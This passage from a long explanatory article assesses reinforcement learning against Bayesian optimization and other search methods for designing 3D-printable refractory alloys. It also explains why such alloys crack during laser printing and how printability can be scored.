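A genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary search, is simpler. For example, it might average Nb40Mo20Ta20W10Ti10 and Nb20Mo20Ta10W10Ti40 to get Nb30Mo20Ta15W10Ti25, then move 5% from tantalum to titanium at random. It needs no estimate of uncertainty, but it needs many scores. A population of 100 over 50 generations requires 5,000, about a hundred times the number of alloys that Mulukutla and colleagues made in their whole campaign. For this reason, *Uncertainty-aware mixed-variable machine learning for materials design*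 rejects genetic algorithms in favor of Bayesian optimization when experiments are costly. A fast predictor, however, can compute 5,000 scores in a few seconds.

### An advantage from six dimensions

The most direct evidence for reinforcement learning comes from a 2025 study in which Xian and colleagues compared it with Bayesian optimization using expected improvement. They tested a model-based agent, which learns from a predictor's outputs, and an "on-the-fly" agent, which learns directly from experimental results. The agents did better than Bayesian optimization when the search had six or more variables.

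Part of the comparison used mathematical functions whose lowest point is known. One of them, the Rastrigin function, is

f(x) = 10d + Σ [xᵢ² − 10 cos(2πxᵢ)],

where d is the number of variables. It looks like a bowl covered in regular dents, with its lowest point in the middle. Over the usual range, from −5.12 to 5.12, there are 11 dents along each axis, which makes about 26 billion in ten dimensions. A program that only moves downhill gets stuck in one of them. The Ackley function is nearly flat except for a deep, narrow valley at the center.

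Expected improvement often shrinks almost to zero late in a search, which makes its maximum hard to compute. Xian and colleagues therefore also tried its logarithm. In ten dimensions, the logarithm improved Bayesian optimization on the Ackley function, but on the Rastrigin function both versions still performed worse than the agent. The study's maps of the points each method tried, which Lookman and colleagues reproduce, show that Bayesian optimization concentrated on a ring around the best point, while the agent spread its attempts more widely.

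The alloy test used up to ten elements: carbon, aluminum, vanadium, chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, copper and molybdenum. Molybdenum was the only one of the four main refractory metals included, and it could make up at most 10% of the alloy. The score combined yield strength, ultimate strength (the highest stress a metal can carry) and elongation, all predicted by neural networks rather than measured in a laboratory. The team ran each method 64 times at every number of dimensions. With ten elements, the reinforcement learning agent's final scores were better, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

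A statistically significant lead can still be small. With 64 pairs of runs, an average lead of a third of the standard deviation of the differences is enough to reach p < 0.01. If the differences followed a bell curve, an agent with that lead would win only about 63% of the pairs. The real lead may well have been bigger. Its size matters more to a laboratory than the p-value, because a laboratory runs its search once.

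The comparison also depends on how much random data each method starts with. Bayesian optimization began with 20 random alloys, while the on-the-fly agent began with 300 random transitions. If the agent takes about ten steps to complete a recipe and needs a measurement only at the end, those transitions amount to about 30 alloys, which is not many more than 20. Zhuang and Rielli's plan resembles the model-based version, which avoids these initial measurements but depends on the predictor.

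Xian and colleagues also found that the methods worked well together, with Bayesian optimization exploring early and the agent then learning from the alloys it had picked. This may be the most useful result for a laboratory, because Bayesian optimization can work with very few measurements.

A refractory alloy search may not reach six dimensions. Xian and colleagues label their alloy tests by the number of elements, but the elements' shares must add up to 100%, so the number of variables is one less. A search among niobium, molybdenum, tantalum, tungsten and titanium would have only four. *Towards Autonomous Experimentation* (2025) simulated a search of that size, with vanadium in place of tantalum, starting from 40 known alloys. It used Bayesian optimization to adjust how the design problem was set up, and over 30 campaigns most of the improvement came early in the 40 rounds. However, printing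 settings or a longer list of elements would add dimensions.

### How strong the opponent was

Xian and colleagues compared their agents with a fairly basic form of Bayesian optimization. Wakabayashi and Otsuka call a Gaussian process combined with expected improvement only a starting point for real laboratories. Other researchers have found that Bayesian optimization's trouble with many variables comes largely from poor settings.

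Bayesian optimization can struggle with many variables because points move farther apart as variables are added. If each of d variables lies between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two random points averages d/6. With a length scale of 0.5, the correlation at that typical distance is 0.26 for four variables, 0.04 for ten and practically zero for a hundred. The program's measurements then provide almost no information about untested points. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) changed the program's initial assumptions to favor longer length scales when there are more variables. In this example, increasing the length scale in proportion to the square root of d would keep the correlation at 0.26. With their change, the standard method beat more elaborate ones on several realistic problems.

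A related fault arises when the program fits the length scale. The program improves its first guess in small steps, following the slope of a curve that measures how well the predictor fits the data. If the first guess is too short, the slope is practically zero and the guess never changes. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identifies this as a major cause of failure and corrects it with a better first guess. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) tested a similar correction on problems with 124 to 6,392 variables. The corrected version performed about as well as the best existing methods, while a version with a common default guess failed on the two largest problems.

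Many researchers used to believe that Bayesian optimization worked only up to about 20 variables, but even by that standard, ten should be manageable. Better settings might therefore have narrowed the gap that Xian and colleagues found, although nobody can tell by how much without repeating the test.

Longer length scales help with only some functions. Papenmeier and colleagues point out that two of their own test problems have a simple structure that suits longer length scales. A function that changes quickly needs a short length scale, and then a Gaussian process can't model it as a whole. The Rastrigin function, which has billions of local minima, is an extreme example.

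The comparison depends a good deal on whether alloys behave like the Rastrigin function, and they probably don't. Strength tends to change fairly smoothly with composition while the phase stays the same, then abruptly where a brittle compound starts to form. That means a few abrupt changes rather than the function's billions of local minima. The simulated alloy test is more relevant, but its "measurements" came from neural networks, which can smooth out those abrupt changes.

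### AIMatDesign and its metallic glass

The other main evidence comes from AIMatDesign, the program Yu and colleagues built to design metallic glasses. It starts from TD3, a standard policy-based agent, and adds a pool of past experience and help from a language model.

A classifier first estimates the probability that a recipe will form a metallic glass in bulk, and the agent receives that probability minus 0.5 as its reward. If the probability is above 0.5, a second predictor estimates the recipe's properties, and the agent earns more for improving them and for reaching each target. A new recipe that meets every target earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If such a recipe is already in the database, the reward shrinks each time the agent returns to it, so the agent can't keep earning the same reward for a known alloy.

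AIMatDesign relies most on its pool of differences between known alloys when the agent is doing badly. If the agent's average reward falls below the pool's, the program replaces part of the next training batch with more successful examples from the pool.

During the first 80% of training, the language model, GPT-4o, can revise the property predictor by choosing one to three extra inputs. This happens when predictions for similar recipes vary too much, or when the agent's estimates stop matching the rewards. The program keeps a revision only if it passes a cross-validation check. In the last 20% of training, GPT-4o rates promising recipes from −1 to 1 using expert knowledge, and the rating becomes part of the reward.

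In one case, a revision cut the variance in predicted elongation among similar recipes from 7.29 to 1.53. The lower variance makes the agent's training more stable, but consistent predictions can still be wrong.

Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of up to 128 steps, so it could use the predictors up to 128,000 times. The genetic algorithm and a grid search, which tries evenly spaced recipes, had the same limit. The table shows how often each method found a recipe predicted to meet all the targets.

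| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Grid search | 5.8% |
| Genetic algorithm (NSGA-II) | 14.7% |
| Best standard agent (TD3) | 45.3% |
| AIMatDesign | 50.3% |

The agents clearly searched these predictors more efficiently than the genetic algorithm did, but every success was measured with predictors, not laboratory tests. Without the language model's revisions to the predictor, AIMatDesign's success rate was 45.8%, barely above that of TD3. If the revised predictor was also used to score the final recipes, part of AIMatDesign's lead may come from the change in scoring.

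The table also has no result for Bayesian optimization. Yu and colleagues write that the method loses efficiency in complex searches with many dimensions, but they did not test it here. Their comparison therefore can't show whether an agent beats the method laboratories would most likely use instead.

A higher success rate may not help a laboratory much, because even at 14.7%, a thousand attempts would produce about 147 successful recipes, more than most groups could make. The harder problem is identifying which of those recipes have properties that the predictor overestimated.

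Yu and colleagues made some of their glasses. The best, Zr63Cu15Al10Ni10Fe2, had a yield strength of 1,671 MPa and an elongation of 10.2% in compression at room temperature. It was stronger and less ductile than predicted (1,485 MPa and 14.3%). A similar glass without iron reached 1,493 MPa and 6.8%, so the iron improved both properties.

The alloy is a real improvement, but it is not exceptional. In the team's dataset, which also includes other kinds of alloys, the average strength is 1,549 MPa and the average elongation is 10.0%. A fifth of the alloys with a recorded strength exceed 1,843 MPa, and a fifth of those with a recorded elongation exceed 15%. The paper reports no laboratory tests of recipes from the genetic algorithm, so the experiment shows that an agent can lead to a good glass but does not show that it leads to a better one than other methods do.

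The results are less encouraging for refractory alloys. When Yu and colleagues ran the program on 35 base metals, it succeeded almost every time with gold, zinc and silver but much less often with tantalum. Niobium and hafnium were also difficult. This may be partly because the goal was to form a glass, and a metal that rarely does so can still make a good crystalline alloy.

### Whether the order of choices matters

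A more basic objection is that choosing an alloy's composition is not really a sequence of decisions. A program can add the same five elements in 120 different orders and end up with the same alloy. A programmer can fix the order to avoid the repetition, but then the order is arbitrary.

When an agent adds 10% niobium to a recipe, the program knows exactly what the next recipe will be, unlike in Go, where a player has to respond to an opponent. The only unknown is how good the alloy is. Bayesian optimization and genetic algorithms can search for the best alloy directly, without splitting the problem into steps.

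*Data-Driven Design for Metamaterials and Multiscale Systems* (2023) raises the same objection for metamaterials, whose properties come from their internal geometry. It considers ordinary optimization a more natural way to design them and calls for any proposed use of reinforcement learning to be compared with it. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* is more favorable to reinforcement learning and notes that many design and synthesis problems can be written as Markov decision processes. This is a weak reason to use reinforcement learning, because almost any choice can be written that way.

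A reinforcement learning agent normally learns to maximize its average return, while a laboratory needs one excellent alloy. Suppose one policy always produces recipes that score 0.70, and another produces nine that score 0.50 for every one that scores 0.95. Training would favor the first because the second averages 0.545, even though the second finds the better alloy. A programmer can reduce this problem by saving the best recipe from every episode, but the agent still learns to maximize its average return.

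Defenders of reinforcement learning can reply that building a recipe in steps helps the search even if the metal doesn't depend on those steps. The steps replace one choice among 4.6 million five-element recipes with a handful of choices with at most 101 options each. What the agent learns about a partial recipe also applies to every recipe that begins the same way. This could explain why agents gained most in searches with many variables, where considering complete recipes one by one is hard.

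One argument for reinforcement learning is that alloy processing happens in steps whose order matters. Annealing a metal after cold rolling removes much of the hardness that rolling added, while annealing it before rolling leaves that hardness in place. *Computational Discovery of Energy-Efficient Heat Treatment for Microstructure Design* (2022) uses deep reinforcement learning for this kind of problem, in which each step starts from the structure that the previous step produced.

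Making a printed alloy also involves such a sequence, because the laser settings determine the microstructure that a later heat treatment will change. A laboratory could also inspect a part for cracks after printing and then decide whether to heat it as planned, change the treatment or discard it. An agent that could respond to the inspection would have an advantage over a method that fixes the whole recipe in advance. But it would need a model that predicts how each step changes the metal, which is harder to build than one that estimates strength from composition. Zhuang and Rielli describe a program that proposes compositions, so for now the objection applies to their plan.

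### Newer rivals

Some newer methods use neural networks to search large spaces without treating design as a sequence. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep active optimization for complex systems*, present one called DANTE, which looks for the best single design. It starts from one recipe, makes random variants and gives each a score:

score = v + c√[2 ln N/(n + 1)].

Here v is the value a neural network predicts, N is the number of visits to the current recipe, n is the number of visits to the variant, and c sets the size of the bonus for unfamiliar recipes. A variant visited five times gets about 40% of the bonus of an unvisited one. If a variant scores higher than the current recipe, the program moves to it. Otherwise it stays and makes more variants. Repeated visits to an area reduce the bonus there until the program moves on, so it doesn't get stuck on a merely decent recipe.

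DANTE found the optimum of test functions with up to 2,000 variables, but it usually started with about 200 results. Bayesian optimization was faster when there were fewer than ten variables and only about 20 starting results. A laboratory that has just begun printing a new family of alloys is closer to this second case.

Wei and colleagues also compared DANTE with a reinforcement learning agent on a simulated lunar landing. DANTE did at least as well from a fixed starting position, and the agent performed almost at random early in its training. With training, the agent could also learn to land from other positions. Similarly, an agent trained on many sets of alloy targets could propose a recipe for a new engine part without starting another search. This advantage matters less to a project with one fixed set of criteria.

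The alloy searches with DANTE covered 27 elements, including tungsten, molybdenum, niobium and tantalum, but they targeted magnetic and electrical properties and used quantum-mechanical calculations instead of laboratory tests. On one task, DANTE used 140 results to find compositions with 20% better magnetic properties. It has not yet been shown to improve strength at high temperature.

*Information-Theoretic Multi-Model Fusion for Target-Oriented Adaptive Sampling in Materials Design* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Bayesian optimization but replaces the single Gaussian process with an ensemble of linear, tree-based and neural models. The program tends to test candidates that the models agree are good, but it may also test one they disagree about to find out which model is right.

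The method was tested on 14 materials design tasks, each with between 600 and 4 million candidates. Each search began with 20 deliberately poor examples and tested ten more candidates per round. The method found candidates from the top ten on every task, typically within 100 tests. Printing 100 alloys is still a lot of work, but it is more realistic than printing 128,000.

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same function. On the Rastrigin function with 20 variables, Zhang and colleagues' method was still up to 50 points from the optimum after 1,000 tests, while Wei and colleagues' method, DANTE, reached it exactly within 1,000. But Wei and colleagues allowed only values in steps of 0.1, which include the exact optimum, and DANTE usually had more results to start from. Researchers also disagree about an older method, the ordinary Gaussian process. Zhang and colleagues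 consider it fundamentally unsuited to searches with many variables and little data, but Papenmeier and colleagues found that it works well with the right settings.

Other researchers combine the approaches. *Optimizing the Unknown* (2025) addresses a weakness of Bayesian optimization by adding reinforcement learning, so that the program can plan several experiments ahead. However, according to the paper, earlier methods of this kind needed a lot of computing and still explored difficult problems poorly.

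Zhuang and Rielli could settle part of the question for their own alloys fairly easily. They could give their agent, a genetic algorithm and a well-tuned form of Bayesian optimization the same predictor, let each score the same number of recipes, then print a few of the best from each. The searches would take only computer time. If all three methods proposed similar alloys, the team could use the simplest one and put the effort saved into better measurements.

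## Why refractory alloys crack in the printer, and how composition can help

Printing even a few alloys for such a comparison may be hard, because a composition with excellent predicted strength can come out of the printer full of cracks. If the alloy falls apart on the build plate, the laboratory has no sample to test for strength or oxidation.

### How the machines work

Laser powder bed fusion takes place in a closed chamber, usually filled with argon to keep oxygen away from the hot metal. A blade or roller spreads a layer of powder, often about 0.03 mm thick, over a metal plate, and a laser melts the powder in parallel tracks about 0.1 mm apart. The melt pool reaches into the solid metal below, so the new layer fuses with the old one. The pool freezes as soon as the beam moves on. The plate then drops by one layer's thickness and the process repeats, so a part 30 mm tall takes about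 1,000 layers at 0.03 mm each.

The metal cools at 100,000 to 10 million °C per second, according to the 2026 review *Laser Additively Manufactured High-Entropy Alloys*. At 1 million °C per second, it cools by 2,000 °C in two thousandths of a second, while metal less than a millimeter away may be barely warm.

Electron-beam printing also melts a bed of powder, but in a vacuum, which keeps oxygen out. The beam can sweep across the whole bed and heat it before melting starts, often to a much higher temperature than the bed of a laser printer reaches. In a vacuum, though, elements such as chromium and aluminum evaporate easily from the melt.

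In directed energy deposition, a nozzle feeds powder or wire into the path of the beam. The process is coarser than powder-bed printing, and the metal cools more slowly, at 100 to 10,000 °C per second. Guo and colleagues, for example, printed a niobium-based alloy with a laser spot 1.3 mm wide and layers 0.2 mm thick. The machine can also mix powders of different metals as it prints, so a laboratory can change the composition from one sample to the next without ordering a new alloy powder. *A critical review on additive manufacturing of refractory alloys* describes how Moorehead and colleagues printed arrays of molybdenum-niobium-tantalum-tungsten alloys this way. Mixing powders would be very useful for testing an agent's proposals, although an alloy that survives directed energy deposition may still crack in a powder bed, where it cools faster.

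### What goes wrong

If the laser delivers too little energy, some powder doesn't melt. Under a microscope, this shows up as irregular gaps between tracks or layers, often with whole powder grains inside them. Powder blends of separate elements make this more likely because the elements melt at very different temperatures. A laser powerful enough to melt tungsten, for example, can boil away some of the titanium, which boils at about 3,290 °C.

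Too much energy makes the metal boil under the beam. The vapor pushes a deep, narrow cavity, called a keyhole, into the liquid. When the cavity collapses, it can trap gas, which leaves rounded pores near the bottom of the track.

Cracks can form while the metal is still freezing. The first crystals grow into the liquid as branches called dendrites, and the last liquid remains as thin films between them. The solid shrinks as it cools and pulls on these films. If no more liquid can flow in, a crack opens. Such cracks follow the boundaries between dendrites or crystals, and their surfaces look smooth and rounded because liquid metal covered them when they formed.

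Other cracks form in the solid metal once it has cooled below its brittle transition temperature and can no longer relieve stress by deforming. These cracks have sharp edges and no sign of liquid on their faces. In printed tungsten, cracks mostly start at tungsten oxides and spread along the boundaries between crystals.

Oxygen can make the metal brittle without leaving any visible defect. Much of it comes in with the powder, because fine grains have a large surface area on which oxide forms. In an example from the January review, Awasthi and colleagues printed C103, a niobium alloy with hafnium and titanium. The printed metal contained 455 parts per million of oxygen, more than twice the limit in the industry standard. The powder had already contained 444, so a cleaner chamber would have made almost no difference. In pure niobium, high oxygen raised the tensile strength to 639 MPa but cut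 elongation by about 90%, so a reward based only on strength would favor the more brittle metal.

### Stress in the cooling metal

A freshly printed layer shrinks as it cools, but the solid metal underneath holds it in place. If the layer can't shrink at all and doesn't deform permanently, the stress in it is

σ = EαΔT/(1 − ν).

E is the metal's stiffness, α the fraction by which it expands per degree, ΔT the change in temperature, and ν Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material narrows when stretched. For molybdenum, E is about 320 gigapascals (GPa), α about 5.1 millionths per degree and ν about 0.29. Cooling by 300 °C would shrink a free piece by only 0.15%, but if the piece can't shrink, the same cooling causes a stress of about 690 MPa.

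The table gives the same estimate for other metals, using expansion figures from the January review for the refractory metals and typical handbook values for the rest.

| Metal | E (GPa) | α (millionths per °C) | ν | Stress after cooling by 300 °C (MPa) | Brittle transition temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 410 | 4.5 | 0.28 | 770 | 200–400 °C |
| Molybdenum | 320 | 5.1 | 0.29 | 690 | About 100 °C |
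| Tantalum | 186 | 6.5 | 0.34 | 550 | Far below 0 °C |
| Niobium | 105 | 7.3 | 0.40 | 380 | Well below 0 °C if pure |
| Nickel | 200 | 13.3 | 0.31 | 1,160 | None |

Nickel has the highest calculated stress, at 1,160 MPa, yet many nickel alloys print well. Nickel avoids cracking because it yields long before the stress gets that high, which tungsten can't do when cold. The main problem with tungsten and molybdenum is therefore their brittleness when cold, more than an unusual tendency to build up stress, although they also cool through a much wider temperature range than nickel.

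This is why heating the build plate helps so much. A part kept above its brittle transition temperature during printing can deform a little to relieve the stress, then cool slowly and evenly. Ledford and colleagues heated tungsten powder to about 1,800 °C before melting it with an electron beam, and the parts had no cracks. Rock and colleagues printed crack-free molybdenum on a plate at 1,000 to 1,200 °C. Ren and colleagues used a laser to print tungsten without cracks on plates at 1,150 and 1,500 °C.

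Few laser printers can get that hot, however, and long heating lets the crystals in tungsten regrow, which can weaken it. Hot isostatic pressing, which squeezes a part with hot gas from all sides, can also repair cracks after printing. Four hours at 1,800 °C and 180 MPa removed cracks from printed tungsten. But the gas can't close a crack that reaches the surface, because it gets into the crack too. A composition that stays ductile at room temperature would make much of this equipment and work unnecessary.

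### Why energy density is a poor guide

Printer operators often summarize the laser settings in one number, the volumetric energy density,

energy density = P/(v·h·t),

where P is the laser power, v its speed, h the distance between tracks and t the layer thickness. At 300 watts and 800 mm/s, with tracks 0.1 mm apart and layers of 0.03 mm, this is 300/(800 × 0.1 × 0.03) = 125 J/mm³. Heating tungsten from room temperature and melting it takes at least 12 J/mm³, so this setting supplies about ten times as much. The metal reflects part of the light, and much of the rest spreads into metal that is already solid.

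The formula doesn't account for how quickly the energy arrives. A laser at 150 watts and 400 mm/s also delivers 125 J/mm³, but the heat has twice as long to spread. By a common approximation, the temperature rise at the surface is proportional to P/√v, which makes it about 41% higher at 300 watts and 800 mm/s. The faster setting could therefore cause keyholes even if the slower one melts the powder without trouble. The formula also omits the width of the laser spot and every property of the metal.

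*The Optimization of Process and Microstructure of Mo-Re Alloy* (2026) reports that molybdenum-rhenium samples were densest when printed at 208 to 250 J/mm³, but that different combinations of power and speed with the same energy density produced different microstructures and defects. A crack-free tungsten-niobium alloy in the January review needed 476 J/mm³, so an energy density that suits one alloy doesn't necessarily suit another. A predictor that learns printability should have power, speed, track spacing and layer thickness as separate inputs.

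### Giving printability a number

An agent can learn to prefer printable alloys only if its program can score each alloy's printability. For cracking during solidification, the simplest measure is the freezing range, the difference between the temperatures at which an alloy starts and finishes freezing. A wider range gives the liquid films between the grains more time to tear.

Rapid freezing widens the range. The usual calculation, the Scheil model, assumes that atoms mix freely in the liquid and don't move at all in the solid. If the solid takes up only a fraction k of the added element's share in the liquid, the liquid becomes richer in that element as freezing goes on:

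C = C₀(1 − f)^(k − 1),

where C₀ is the starting share of the added element and f the fraction of metal that has frozen. Take an invented alloy with 5% of an element for which k is 0.5. When 90% has frozen, the remaining liquid contains 15.8% of it. If each percent lowers the melting point by 10 °C, that liquid freezes 108 °C below the temperature at which freezing began.

Two alloys can have the same freezing range and crack very differently, because what matters most is how quickly the crystals join up at the end. The crack-susceptibility index measures this as the steepest value of

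|dT/d√f|

when the metal is almost solid. Between 90% and 95% frozen, the invented alloy's freezing temperature falls by another 65 °C while √f rises by only 0.026, so the index is about 2,500 °C. If the temperature fell by just 10 °C over the same interval, the index would be about 385 °C, and the crystals would join up much sooner.

CALPHAD software can calculate the freezing range and the index for thousands of compositions. *Large Language Model‐Informed Dual‐Track AI Framework*, a 2026 paper, took this approach with nickel superalloys. A language model first drew up design rules from metallurgical knowledge, including one about the ratio of aluminum to titanium. Scheil calculations then confirmed that a lower ratio reduced both the freezing range and the index.

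For refractory alloys, these measures can be badly misleading on their own. Pure tungsten freezes at a single temperature, so its freezing range is zero, and an agent that judged printability by freezing range would rate it as perfect. Yet tungsten is one of the hardest metals to print without cracks. The agent also needs the brittle transition temperature or, better, the gap between it and the build plate's temperature. Composition can change this gap a good deal. According to the January review, adding 47.5% rhenium by weight to molybdenum lowers the transition by about 250 °C, but rhenium is so expensive that few designers would want to use that much.

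The transition temperature is much harder to predict than the freezing range because it depends on impurities and crystal size as well as composition. Hinrichs and colleagues wrote that no simulation could yet predict room-temperature ductility accurately. A design program might therefore score the less important kind of cracking precisely, but only roughly score the kind that most often ruins tungsten and molybdenum.

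Pores are easier to handle. A program can estimate the size of the melt pool from the alloy's melting point, heat capacity and thermal conductivity, and then check whether neighboring pools overlap. A standard test for complete melting is

(h/W)² + (t/D)² ≤ 1,

where W and D are the pool's width and depth. With tracks 0.1 mm apart and layers of 0.03 mm, a pool 0.12 mm wide and 0.06 mm deep gives 0.94 and passes. If a faster laser shrinks the pool to 0.11 by 0.05 mm, the sum is 1.19 and some powder will stay unmelted. A pool that is very deep for its width points to keyholes instead.

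Repeating these checks over many combinations of power and speed produces a map of safe settings. The share of combinations that pass can serve as the alloy's score. If 120 of 400 pass, the score is 0.30. If only eight pass, it is 0.02, and a small drift in laser power could spoil the part. At one millisecond per combination, each map takes 0.4 seconds, so mapping all 10,626 recipes in a five-element search with 5% steps would take about 71 minutes.

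Sheikh, Vela and colleagues (2023), in *High-throughput Alloy and Process Design for Metal Additive Manufacturing*, combined models of heat, microstructure and defects to map printability in this way, since experiments alone can't cover so many compositions and settings. They then compared the predictions with real prints. At Carnegie Mellon University, language-model agents now do part of this work. The agents calculate an alloy's properties and pass them to a melt-pool model, which maps the settings that would leave powder unmelted, according to 3D Printing Industry's *CMU researchers develop agentic AI workflow to evaluate LPBF alloy printability*. Such a map doesn't cover cracking, so an alloy with a large safe area can still crack as it cools.

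### Refractory alloys that people have printed

The table shows some of the results that the January review collects. Most of the strengths come from compression tests, which can hide cracks.

| Alloy | Process | Cracks and pores | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | Electron beam, powder heated to 1,800 °C | No cracks | 282 MPa at 800 °C, tension |
| Tungsten with 7% nickel and 3% iron by weight | Laser powder bed fusion | No cracks | 1,198 MPa, tension |
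| TZM (molybdenum with a little titanium, zirconium and carbon) | Powder bed | No cracks, but at most 80% dense | Not given |
| NbMoTa, NbMoTaTi and NbMoTaNi | Laser powder bed fusion | Cracks | Not given |
| NbMoTaTi0.5Ni0.5 | Laser powder bed fusion | No cracks or pores | 2,297 MPa at 25 °C and 651 MPa at 1,000 °C, compression |
| WMoTaNb with 0.5% carbon by weight | Electron beam | No cracks or pores | 1,200 MPa, compression |
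| WMoTaNbVFeCoCrNi | Electron beam | Cracks and pores | 915 MPa at 1,200 °C, compression |

Small changes in composition can prevent cracking. WMoTaNb cracked severely in an electron-beam printer until Xiao and colleagues added graphite. Nickel and iron also prevent cracking in tungsten because they melt first and bind the tungsten grains together, but that binder would melt at around 1,450 °C, so the alloy would lose much of the heat resistance that tungsten is chosen for.

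The niobium-molybdenum-tantalum alloys are a difficult case for a search program. Adding titanium or nickel alone didn't stop the cracks, but adding both together, at half the amount of each, did. An agent rewarded for printability after every step would gain little from the first addition, so it would have to learn the value of the combination from complete recipes. A rule that scored each element's printability separately would not capture the benefit of combining them.

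Other additions make a metal stronger but harder to print. In *Additive Manufacturing of Tungsten-Alloyed Tantalum from Polyhedral Shaped Powder Blends*, Rittinghaus, Wilms and colleagues added up to 7.5% tungsten to tantalum. The resulting alloy was hard and chemically uniform, but cracking got worse as the tungsten content rose.

The January review's list also shows why tables like it are risky sources of training data. It gives a high-temperature strength for only two of its medium- and high-entropy alloys, and the one that reached 915 MPa at 1,200 °C had both cracks and pores. For many others, it doesn't record whether anyone looked for cracks. One alloy, Nb-40Ti-20Ta, appears twice with the same reference, and a program trained on the list would learn from both entries. One entry lists cracks and a compressive strength of 1,000 MPa, and the other lists no cracks and 2,026 MPa.

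Two experiments with more ductile compositions went better. Mooraj and colleagues printed TiZrNbTa by laser powder bed fusion from a blend of elemental powders. They chose the laser settings from a map calculated with a model, and the printed alloy was almost free of defects. According to the January review, its mechanical properties were comparable to those of the cast alloy, and its stiffness varied less with direction. This is good evidence that a laser printer can print a refractory high-entropy alloy without ready-made alloy powder.

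Guo and colleagues printed Nb40Ta25Ti15Hf15Zr5, the alloy that was stronger at 1,000 °C when printed than when cast. They began with transition layers on a titanium plate and raised the heat gradually so that the laser wouldn't burn through, then remelted the layers to even out the composition. They bought zirconium already alloyed with niobium because pure zirconium powder can explode. The printed wall measured 50 × 11 × 3.5 mm and had no surface cracks. At room temperature, samples yielded at 747 MPa in tension and stretched by 14.8% before breaking, somewhat less than the cast alloy. Holding the printed alloy at 1,000 °C for an hour hardly changed its strength at that temperature.

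But the alloy's yield strength at 1,100 °C is only 305 MPa, well short of Gao and colleagues' target for turbine blades. Its density is about 10.6 g/cm³ by the usual mixing rule, which exceeds their limit. Titanium, zirconium and hafnium help an alloy print without cracking, but they also lower its melting point. A reward that weights printability heavily may therefore push the agent toward alloys too soft for the hottest parts.

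### Choosing the alloy and the laser settings together

Finding good settings for a single alloy can take many prints. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *3D Printing parameter optimisation combined with heat treatment*, used 63 trials and machine learning to print an alloy of titanium, niobium, tantalum, zirconium and molybdenum at up to 99.9% of full density. Ten candidates would need 630 trials at that rate. A team that printed every candidate with the same settings might reject a good alloy just because those settings didn't suit it.

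Fabbaloo's *Knowledge Guided AI Designs Stronger, More Printable Metal Alloys* (2026) describes UQ-KGAT, a framework that chooses an alloy's composition and print settings together. The team, led by researchers at Northeastern University in China, first drew up a graph of known influences, such as the effect of composition on how an alloy freezes. A neural network uses these links when it learns from the data, so it doesn't have to infer every relationship from a small number of samples. It also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. A genetic algorithm then searches for combinations of alloy and settings with few predicted defects, while avoiding regions where the predictions are uncertain.

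For nickel superalloys, the team had data on 142 samples made by directed energy deposition from only five alloys, so the data showed much more about printer settings than about composition. The team still used the program to design a new alloy, KG-AMS, that printed well at about 1,500 watts and 10 mm/s. Defects covered 0.037% to 0.133% of its cross-sectional area. The alloy's tensile strength was 1,307 MPa at room temperature, with 22.2% elongation, and 655 MPa at 900 °C, with 7.5% elongation.

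The team then applied the same framework to aluminum, using 163 samples from published papers. The resulting alloy reached 99.96% of full density in laser powder bed fusion. Fabbaloo suggests the method may therefore work for other kinds of alloy. That is plausible, but one success in each family doesn't show how often the method would fail, and refractory alloys would be a harder test. Nickel and aluminum stay ductile when cold, so the framework has had to avoid pores and cracking during solidification, but not the brittle cracking typical of tungsten. For refractory alloys, the graph would also need links for the brittle transition temperature and for oxygen.

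Encouragingly, though, the nickel work used little more than twice as many samples as Jiang and colleagues printed for one refractory alloy. UNSW could plausibly make a dataset of that size, which would be more useful if it covered more than five compositions.

UQ-KGAT doesn't use reinforcement learning, but a reinforcement learning agent could also choose the composition and laser settings together, by selecting the laser's power and speed after the last element. It could also adjust the laser during the print. The January review describes early work on other metals in which reinforcement learning tunes the settings in response to sensor readings, but found no one who had yet done this with a refractory alloy.

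### GRX-810, the article's example

Zhuang and Rielli cite GRX-810, a NASA alloy, as an example of what computational design can do. They describe it as 1,000 times more durable at high temperatures than traditional alloys. It is mostly nickel, cobalt and chromium, with only small additions of refractory metals, so it isn't a refractory alloy. Fine particles of yttrium oxide, a ceramic, are spread throughout the alloy and obstruct dislocations.

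*A 3D Printable Alloy Designed for Extreme Environments*, the 2023 paper that introduced GRX-810, describes a "model-driven" design process. NASA's researchers used thermodynamic modeling to choose the composition, as Design Engineering reported. They did not use reinforcement learning. Laser powder bed fusion spreads the oxide through the metal during printing, while older methods need long and expensive milling to mix it in.

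The 1,000-fold figure refers to creep, the study's main measure of strength, according to Inverse's *New High-Tech Alloy Could Enable Nuclear Space Travel*. It applies at 1,093 °C (2,000 °F) and is relative to conventional wrought nickel alloys that are common in 3D printing. GRX-810 had only about twice the ordinary strength of those alloys and about twice their resistance to oxidation.

Creep depends so strongly on stress that a 1,000-fold improvement is less dramatic than it sounds. If a conventional alloy has a stress exponent of 5, cutting its load to a quarter slows its creep by a factor of 4⁵, or about 1,000. The improvement is still very valuable for a part that must run for thousands of hours. But wrought nickel alloys are fairly easy to beat at 1,093 °C, which is close to their limit. A single-crystal superalloy such as CMSX-4 would be much harder to beat.

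GRX-810 shows that computer models can help design a printable alloy with excellent creep resistance, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can do the same with metals that are brittle at room temperature. Its oxide particles may be easier to adapt to those metals than its composition. Printed tungsten samples with added yttrium oxide had finer crystals and less cracking, according to the January review. An agent that chooses only among metallic elements could not propose oxides, so Zhuang and Rielli would have to add them to its list of ingredients.

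## Testing the printed alloys and updating the model

Once the agent has listed high-scoring recipes, the laboratory must pick the few it can afford to print. Taking the top five is usually a mistake. If Nb40Mo15Ta10W5Ti30 has the highest score, the next four recipes will probably differ from it by only a percent or two, and testing five such samples will improve the predictor little more than testing one.

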